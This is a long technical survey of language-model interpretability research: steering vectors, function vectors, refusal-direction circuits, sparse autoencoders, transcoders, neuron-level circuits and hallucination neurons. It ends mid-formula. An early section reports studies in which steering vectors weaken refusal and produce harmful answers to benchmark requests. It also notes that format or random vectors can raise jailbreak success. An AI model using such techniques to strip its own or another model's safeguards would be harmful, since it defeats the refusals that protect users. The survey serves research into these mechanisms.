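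Prompting controls a model better than steering vectors do, but this matters little for explaining behaviour. A prompt can change many internal representations at once, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the behaviour.

### Side effects

Strong steering makes text less fluent, but some side effects appear while the text still reads well. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues studied vectors that capture the effect of harmful fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can become harmful in unrelated areas. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference between their activations to get a vector. They added this vector to the original model's activations and gave the model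 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI benchmarks.

| Model | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Original with vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 / 0 | 20 / 29 | 23 / 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 / 4 | 22 / 33 | 58 / 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 / 4 | 1 / 8 | 20 / 34 |

The figures are the shares of answers on the two benchmarks that were both harmful and coherent. In all six models tested, steering produced more such answers than the fine-tuning that the vector came from. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect.

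"Broad misalignment" may be too strong a term for this result. The benchmarks consist of direct requests for harmful help, so the vector may mainly have weakened refusal, and a single direction can be enough to do that. Researchers studying emergent misalignment usually look for harmful answers to open-ended questions that don't ask for harm. Cao and colleagues themselves say that models with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests.

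The dose-response curve was also misleading at high strengths. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, 0.3 percent of answers were harmful at a strength of 1, 37 percent at 2.5 and none at 5. Only 4 of the 313 answers at a strength of 5 were coherent, so the absence of harmful answers doesn't mean that the model had become safe again.

Vectors with harmless purposes can cause similar problems. Cao and colleagues cite studies in which steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, or to write its output in a fixed format such as JSON, made jailbreaks more successful. They also cite a study which found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. A higher rate of harmful answers after steering is poor evidence that a vector represents harm, unless random vectors of the same length have a much smaller effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines a stricter control, a vector built in the same way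 but with randomised signs. It measures how much of the target direction this control vector still contains.

### No single direction, or a poor estimate of one?

A vector may fail on many inputs because the behaviour doesn't correspond to a single direction in the model, but depends on several directions or on one that changes with the context. Or a suitable direction may exist, but the contrast pairs give a poor estimate of it, for instance because they differ in other ways. Tan and colleagues considered both explanations, and Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also left the question open. Braun's thesis favours the first explanation.

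The main argument for the first explanation is that better training prompts didn't help. Braun's seven kinds of prompt produced vectors with cosine similarities to one another as low as 0.07, but the vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. For most sets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity of more than 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, so sampling noise doesn't explain the failures either, and any error in the estimate must be systematic.

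But all seven vectors for a behaviour came from the same set of questions, and Braun tested them on those questions too. If some questions are ambiguous or mark the wrong answer as fitting the trait, every vector will seem to fail on them. That could also explain why Tan and colleagues found the same sets of questions hard to steer in two different models. On individual questions, the effects of Braun's vectors agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated. So one vector may push the model's answer to a question the wrong way while another pushes it the right way, which is easier to explain if the vectors are imperfect estimates.

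The gains from tail subtraction support the second explanation more directly, because Ye and colleagues improved the vector and still added only one direction. The success of ReFT-r1 does too, although ReFT-r1 also adjusts the strength to the input. Most of the targets in these experiments were topics or styles, which may be simpler than the traits in Braun's datasets. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) argues that a small part of the vector causes much of the damage, because that part's effect on the output varies erratically between inputs. Removing it leaves the vector's direction and length nearly unchanged.

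Braun trained classifiers on the activations and found directions that separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. This result doesn't support the second explanation, because Braun evaluated the classifiers on their training data, 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random.

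An experiment to decide between the explanations could go as follows.

1. Choose a behaviour with low directional agreement, check the labels by hand, and set aside some of the questions for testing.
2. Use gradient descent to find the single vector that best shifts *all* the training questions the right way.
3. With the same training data, fit a more flexible intervention that can choose between several directions depending on the input.
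4. Compare how many test questions each intervention moves the wrong way.

If the trained vector works well, the difference of means was a poor estimate. If the trained vector fails on many test questions but the flexible intervention doesn't, the behaviour probably needs more than one direction. If both fail, the result is inconclusive, because there may have been too little data or the layer may have been wrong. Even if the trained vector works, that doesn't prove the model normally uses it, because it might work through a dormant pathway.

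There is already some reason to expect that sycophancy has several directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. The heads involved when a user asks "are you sure?" also differ partly from those involved when a user suggests a wrong answer. Contrast pairs that mix these cases could produce scattered difference vectors even if each case has a clear direction. An easy first test would be to group the pairs by case and compute how well the vectors agree within each group.

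## How vectors and attention heads are connected

If a model uses a direction when it runs normally, some earlier part, such as an attention head, must write along that direction, and some later part must respond to it. So "these heads cause the behaviour" and "this direction causes the behaviour" can both be true of the same mechanism. Research on learning from examples has found the heads that write certain vectors, and research on refusal has found heads that a vector acts through.

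### Function vectors

A language model given "hot: cold, big: small, early:" will usually continue with "late", although the prompt never names the task. Doing a task from a few examples in the prompt is called few-shot learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

1. Run the model on many prompts with ten example pairs for one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
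2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the corrupted prompts with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises, and average this over many tasks.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

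They used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation.

| Model | No examples (%) | No examples, vector added (%) | Shuffled examples (%) | Shuffled examples, vector added (%) |
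|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The test included only words the model got right with ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

Choosing particular heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual stream over the same prompts, GPT-J's accuracy without examples rose to only 9.5 percent.

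Function vectors seem to specify a task that later layers carry out, rather than simply making certain answers more likely. The logit lens does give "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when applied to the vector for capital cities. But a vector constructed to give the same top 100 words as the antonym vector produced the right antonym only 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 48.2 percent for the original. Function vectors also have much less effect when added in late layers.

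Some function vectors can be combined. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", made GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list 60 percent of the time. With ten examples in the prompt and no vector, it did so 32 percent of the time. For French translation, the same arithmetic gave the right answer 6 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for ten examples.

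Function vectors don't work equally well across models and tasks. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested them on 11 tasks in up to 36 models. With the default strength and numbers of heads, the vectors reached 90 percent of the model's five-example accuracy in only 20 percent of model-task combinations. Searching over both settings raised this to 52 percent, an optimistic figure because the search kept the best result on the test words. For capital cities in a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, the vector had no real effect until it included 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful of heads carries the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not work at all on Gemma 3 models without examples.

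### Induction heads or function vector heads?

Function vector heads and induction heads are rival explanations of in-context learning. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. It scored every head on both mechanisms and took the top 2 percent for each. In seven models the two lists had no head in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

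This correlation can make ablation results misleading. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when they kept the top function vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The difference between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

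The scoring methods favour function vector heads in this comparison. Their score measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only attention on random text, so heads chosen by the function vector score are more likely to matter for few-shot tasks. The researchers tested the ablations on tasks they hadn't used for scoring, but this doesn't remove the advantage.

Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises because they measured the drop in loss from early to late tokens rather than few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this drop more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank in larger models. The two kinds of head seem to support different abilities that researchers have both called in-context learning.

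Some heads also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. However, function vector heads *without* high induction scores are also important, which counts against this second explanation.

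Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by training two models, each with a billion weights, on the same data. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that induction could have predicted, almost a third of the data. This model was 66 percent less accurate at copying repeated random sequences, and only one of its heads ever reached an induction score above 80 percent, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. Function vector heads still developed and still mattered for few-shot tasks. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, the model's average accuracy was 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model.

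A burst of strong induction heads is therefore not a necessary stage, although the weaker induction that remained might have been enough. The effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On sentiment classification, where the right label often appears among the examples, accuracy fell from 64.6 to 17.4 percent. When the examples on all tasks excluded the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the normal one 15.1 percent, so part of the normal model's apparent few-shot ability was probably label copying.

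### Following a refusal vector downstream

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) started with a vector and looked for the later parts of the model it acts through. They used the refusal direction in three chat models with 2 to 8 billion weights, adding it at every token to cause refusal and subtracting it to suppress refusal.

They compared two runs that processed the same text and differed only in whether the vector was present. The researchers divided the model into connections, each from one part's output to another part's input, and estimated the effect of each connection as

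effect ≈ (sender's output with steering − its output without) · average of ∂m/∂(receiver's input)

where m is the logit of the token that the steered model would write next minus the logit of the unsteered model's choice. The average runs over ten steering strengths up to the full one, which reduces the error that attribution patching makes with large changes. They computed this at every token of the answer where the two runs would choose differently.

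About 10 percent of the connections after the steering layer were enough to keep 85 percent of the vector's effect on the logit difference. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues then compared three refusal vectors: a difference of means, a vector trained on responses that show the desired behaviour, and a vector trained on preferences between opposite responses. The vectors were not very similar (cosines between 0.10 and 0.42), yet for any two of their circuits, the larger contained roughly 90 percent or more of the smaller one's connections. A circuit found with one vector also kept most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large kept less than 10 percent.

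The study's design may explain some of this agreement. All three vectors acted at the same layer, and the researchers generated some of the training responses for the other two by steering with the difference-of-means vector.

The next experiment separated the effect of the heads' attention weights from the effect of the content they copy. At each new token, the researchers ran the model without steering, recorded all attention weights, and forced the steered run to use them. In other interventions, they replaced the copied content in the same way, or removed only the vector's direct contribution to that content or to the MLPs' inputs. The table shows how much of the change in the model's compliance each intervention undid, in percentage points, averaged over adding and subtracting the vector.

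| Intervention during steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze where heads look | 4.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Freeze what heads copy | 65.5 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Remove the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.5 | 62.0 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Remove the vector's direct effect on MLPs | 26.0 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.2 |

Steering changed compliance by about 89 points on average, so freezing where heads look cost only about a tenth of the effect. A little algebra helps to explain this. If the vector s is added at every position, and we ignore normalisation, a head's output becomes

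Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · OV · (xⱼ + s) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ + OV · s

because the attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to one. The head writes the extra term OV · s wherever it attends. The finding may therefore depend on steering at every token. A vector added at a single token can reach later positions only through heads that attend to that token, so attention weights could matter more in that case.

The term OV · s can also be easier to interpret than s. For one of Gemma's vectors, the logit lens gave mostly meaningless fragments. After the vector passed through the OV matrix of one important head, the top 20 words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", which Cheng and colleagues selected as examples. Another head counteracted the steering by writing roughly the opposite of such concepts.

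The study covers one behaviour and one steering layer per model. It doesn't explain what the MLPs do with the vector, even though their direct share of the effect is nearly as large as the heads'. It also doesn't establish how a model refuses without steering. An ordinary harmful request may produce the refusal direction at only a few tokens, and those activations could affect the output by a different path through the model.

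### Steering at chosen heads

A researcher can also add vectors at the heads themselves. In inference-time intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*, the aim is to make a model answer more truthfully. They trained one probe per head to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. In LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, many probes did no better than chance and the best was 83.3 percent accurate. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed each one's output z at every new token:

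z′ = z + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength, usually 15 or 20.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". Steering selected heads raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and from 30.5 to 42.3 percent in LLaMA-7B. In LLaMA-7B, using random directions raised it only to 31.2 percent, and steering all heads only to 35.4 percent. The method may not suit newer designs. *REAL* (2025) found that it failed on Qwen and Llama-3.1 models, probably because groups of heads in these models share keys and values.

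The output matrix turns the added terms into one fixed vector per layer, α Σₕ σₕ θₕ Wₕ. Inference-time intervention is therefore ordinary steering with a vector built from directions the chosen heads can write. This raises the question of whether the choice of heads shows where the model represents truth.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on Alpaca with 16 heads. With the original kind of vector, the heads chosen by probes did much better than random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as training the output matrices of all heads. Of 24 heads drawn at random, 5 worked about as well on their own, and none of the 5 had an accurate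 probe.

Each edit changed only the outputs of the chosen heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of *all* heads in the layer, so the edits were less local than they sound. Even so, as with the edits to stored facts, successful steering through a head doesn't show that the model normally uses that head for the steered behaviour. A trained edit can send later layers a useful signal through a head that normally has nothing to do with truth.

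Choosing heads by patching avoids part of this problem, because patching tests what a head's own output does. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) chose heads this way in three models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Steering at most 1 percent of the heads in the language part of each model raised accuracy by 1.4, 6.5 and 7.9 percentage points. They also introduced a new steering rule, so the choice of heads alone may not explain why their method outperformed earlier ones.

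### Testing heads and a vector together

A rescue experiment combines ablation with steering to test whether a vector accounts for what certain heads contribute to a behaviour. The researcher removes the heads, adds the vector they are thought to supply, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

The heads that Chen and colleagues found to carry a user's stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be good candidates for this test. For questions where the user suggests (B), a researcher could compute the difference between each head's average output after the suggestion and its average output after a neutral remark. Replacing the heads' outputs with their neutral averages should make the model keep more of its correct answers. Adding the differences back at the same heads should make it switch to (B) again, while adding random vectors of the same length should not.

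If the model still keeps its answers, the heads probably contribute something that varies between conversations and that averaging removes. If it gives in again, the average difference is enough to account for their contribution. The researcher could then freeze where later heads attend, and separately what they copy, to find out how the vector affects the answer.

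## Circuits built from neurons and from learned latents

A researcher has to divide MLPs into units before explaining what they do with a refusal vector or any other input. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many are polysemantic, so much recent work has traced circuits through learned latents instead. Results from 2026 suggest that neurons are better units than most researchers assumed.

### Circuits of sparse autoencoder latents

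A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a few active latents and an error, the part it fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) treated every latent and every error as a node in the model's computation. They estimated each node's effect on the output with integrated gradients, a more accurate variant of attribution patching that averages the gradient over ten points between two inputs. They then built the circuit from the nodes with the largest effects.

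Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the paired input differs only in the number of the subject. They scored a circuit C by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average preference for the right verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all nodes set to their averages. For m(C), only the nodes outside the circuit are set to their averages. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, which is a weaker test than the one Wang and colleagues gave that name. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

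Circuits built from latents needed about 100 nodes to account for most of the subject-verb agreement behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of it. Crowdworkers rated Pythia's latents as much easier to interpret than its neurons. Some latents detected whether the subject was plural, some marked the end of the phrase between subject and verb, and others promoted the matching verb form.

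These counts make the latents look better than they should, because an error node contains a whole vector but counts as one node. Without the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits performed far worse. The circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand, with 86 and 223 nodes, had a faithfulness of only 0.21. They also defined a neuron loosely, as any axis of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it.

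### Attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates an MLP instead of rebuilding a single activation. It reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through sparse latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),  ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

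Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the latents' activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. For a single prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph shows the latents as nodes and these contributions as edges, after an algorithm has removed the less important nodes and edges.

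In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped latents with similar meanings, and the resulting graph had links from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also had a shortcut that skipped "Texas".

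They tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but hardly affected "say a capital". When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to make it name California's capital.

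### What the replacement costs

The replacement model only approximates the original. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. In Haiku, the error was 21.7 percent. Adding the errors back makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but it doesn't explain where the errors come from. On one disguised request for malware, almost all nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

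The two models could match perfectly and still work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Latents can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Larger transcoders split such concepts into even more specific latents. Researchers group related latents by hand, which makes the graph readable but adds their judgement to it.

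For many behaviours, the most serious gap is attention, because the graph takes the attention weights as given and so cannot explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. When Haiku correctly answered "(B)" to a question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. A graph of a model giving in to a user who suggests (B) could have the same gap. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

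Researchers have since reproduced many of these findings in small open models. A joint report from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, adds that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure into separate latents. For example, other work suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas the graphs contain separate latents for particular combinations of digits.

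### Measuring neurons before the projection

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with a stricter definition of a neuron. Earlier circuit studies had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. This paper instead used the activations gₖ, before the output matrix (the down-projection) mixes them.

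Suppose one neuron is active, with gₖ = 2 and the output column (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The neuron's contribution is one number before the projection and (1, −1, 1, 1) after it, so a circuit made of output entries needs four nodes to preserve the same effect. In a real model, the column has thousands of entries, and each output entry also includes contributions from other neurons. Unlike the activations, the output has no privileged basis.

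The researchers used the four kinds of agreement sentence from Marks and colleagues. For each kind, they selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested the circuit on 40 others. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries with similar faithfulness and completeness. Using activations removed most of the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders, but with integrated gradients the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits.

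### The RelP rule

RelP, a different way to score neurons, closed the remaining gap. It uses the same formula as attribution patching, but takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output as the original, but the gradient through its nonlinear steps follows the rules below.

| Operation | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The factor that divides the residual stream |
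| Attention | The attention weights |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLPs | The factor σ(p) in p · σ(p) |

Even with the factor s frozen, a neuron in Llama still multiplies two quantities computed from the same input, p and u, so its activation is g = s · p · u. If s = 1, p = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient credits 6 to p and 6 to u, which is twice the true total. RelP corrects this by halving gradients that pass through such a product, so the scores add up correctly from layer to layer. It needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients used ten.

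About 200 neurons selected with RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. Llama has about 459,000 neurons at every token position, and Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. They used the simplified copy only to select neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. Neurons also beat the output entries in two Gemma-2 models, where they did nearly as well as the sparse autoencoders.

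The 200 neurons carry the distinction between singular and plural, but the result doesn't mean that they produce the verb by themselves. The attention heads were still running, and the ablated neurons were held at their average activations, which preserve whatever the test sentences have in common.

Connections were less sparse than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent, which made the graph too large for a person to read.

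### From Dallas to Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and used RelP to pick out 257 neurons. Using automatic descriptions of what makes each neuron fire, they selected 23 and sorted them into the groups from the Haiku study, which were "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

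The study multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This intervention, which it calls steering, is equivalent to adding a multiple of each neuron's output column to the residual stream. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

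Neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, had a large effect by itself. For most of 50 questions about different cities, rescaling it by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests the model had identified the state and that the neuron helps with the step from state to capital.

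The six groups are weaker evidence that Haiku and Llama work alike. The researchers knew which groups to look for and used the neurons' descriptions to select less than a tenth of them. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit because they are always active. The model may still need these neurons, even if they are uninformative about Dallas.

The descriptions can be misleading too. In a set of 10,000 addition problems, one neuron's RelP score separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. Arora and colleagues needed the answers to the problems to find neurons for all ten final digits, which match what Ameisen and colleagues found with latents. They say their method still mainly needs better descriptions and better ways to group neurons.

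### Latents that are neurons in disguise

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of unit inside the same models. They noticed that graphs built from neurons and graphs built from transcoder latents often contained near-copies of the same nodes. They call a latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of latents. They were rare in early layers but typically made up around half of the activations in late layers.

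The other latents depend more on chance. When the researchers trained a transcoder with 32,000 latents twice from different starting points, about 9,800 latents recurred, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. They conclude that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the MLP. This is doubtful, because with a million latents, 22,000 recurred and fewer than half were neuron features.

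Whether neurons or transcoder latents did better depended on the test. Keeping only the most active neurons at each token reproduced the MLP's output poorly. With a linear map trained at each layer to correct that output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although transcoders still reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for predicting the next token. After the correction, however, the units were no longer raw neurons.

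Transcoder latents represented specific word pairs much better than neurons did. For 1,500 common pairs, the best latent's strongest example contained the pair 76 percent of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their highest activations, but became harder to interpret when the researchers included moderate ones. A neuron's label may therefore be accurate when the neuron fires strongly on a prompt but wrong when it fires weakly.

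If a researcher wants learned latents for an MLP, a transcoder may be a better choice than a sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model built so that the true components of each MLP output are known. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower, and its vectors matched the true ones more closely.

### Models with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret from the start, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until about one in 1,000 weights remained nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

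The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the prediction error below a fixed limit when all other nodes were held at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar overall performance.

One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

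1. A neuron in the first MLP fires on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

The researchers used a second circuit to predict an error in the complete model. The model chooses between "]" and "]]" by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. This average should shrink in a long list, causing the model to close a nested list with "]" instead of "]]". The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

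Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer as expected, but this work is preliminary.

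### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

A researcher who replicated this work in February 2026 also found that circuits were mostly smaller in sparse models, but argued that the pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use. In one test, the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", a rule that makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

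Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A model can choose the pronoun that fits the first name, or the one that doesn't fit the second. Both rules work when the names differ in gender, as they did in all the sentences used for pruning. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model was right on 81 percent of sentences with same-gender names, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

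Some nodes also played a different role in the pruned circuit. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every word after pruning. The circuit still worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on words other than names.

The search causes this problem because it tries many combinations of nodes and keeps any that give the right answer, including those that work only because the rest of the network is missing. The replication replaced the removed nodes' activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may produce more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit is also better supported than most, because a prediction based on it held in the full model. RelP is less exposed to this problem because it ranks neurons one by one instead of searching for a combination that works, but errors could still cancel among the thousands of neurons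 it leaves out.

### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, address this weakness directly. They divide the weights rather than the activations, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece reads along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each token. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose full or partial removal changes the output most, and the method adjusts the pieces until even that change is small. A circuit that works only when everything else is absent should fail this test.

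The method also applies to attention, where it found pieces that span several heads. The researchers report less splitting than with transcoders and a better balance between sparsity and accuracy. So far they have decomposed one model with four layers and 67 million weights.

### Where the approaches agree

Subject-verb agreement offers the best comparison between neurons and latents. Circuits of latents in Pythia and Gemma and circuits of neurons in Llama were both interpreted as having early nodes that detect the subject's number and later nodes that promote the matching verb. On Llama, neurons and sparse autoencoder latents also needed circuits of similar size. In the Dallas example, neurons and latents gave similar steps, but each was studied in a different model.

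The sizes of the other circuits can't be compared. Gao and colleagues count single channels of attention heads and of the residual stream as nodes, and their models were trained only on Python. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces of weights with transcoders, but in a model far smaller than Llama. It would be fairer to build circuits from neurons, latents and pieces of weights in one model, then use each circuit to predict the effect of ablations on prompts not used to find it.

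## Hallucination neurons: when detection and intervention disagree

A model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported, such as a citation of a paper that doesn't exist. *H-Neurons*, a December 2025 paper from Tsinghua University, reported that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons are enough to predict when this will happen, and that scaling these neurons changes how the model behaves. Other groups have since tested both claims. They could usually detect hallucinations from a few neurons but mostly failed to reduce hallucinations by changing those neurons.

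### How to select hallucination neurons

To find questions that a model reliably gets right or wrong, the Tsinghua team sampled ten answers to each question from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, not phrases such as "The answer is".

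At each token, they measured the contribution of neuron k as

CETTₖ = |gₖ| · |wₖ| / |M|

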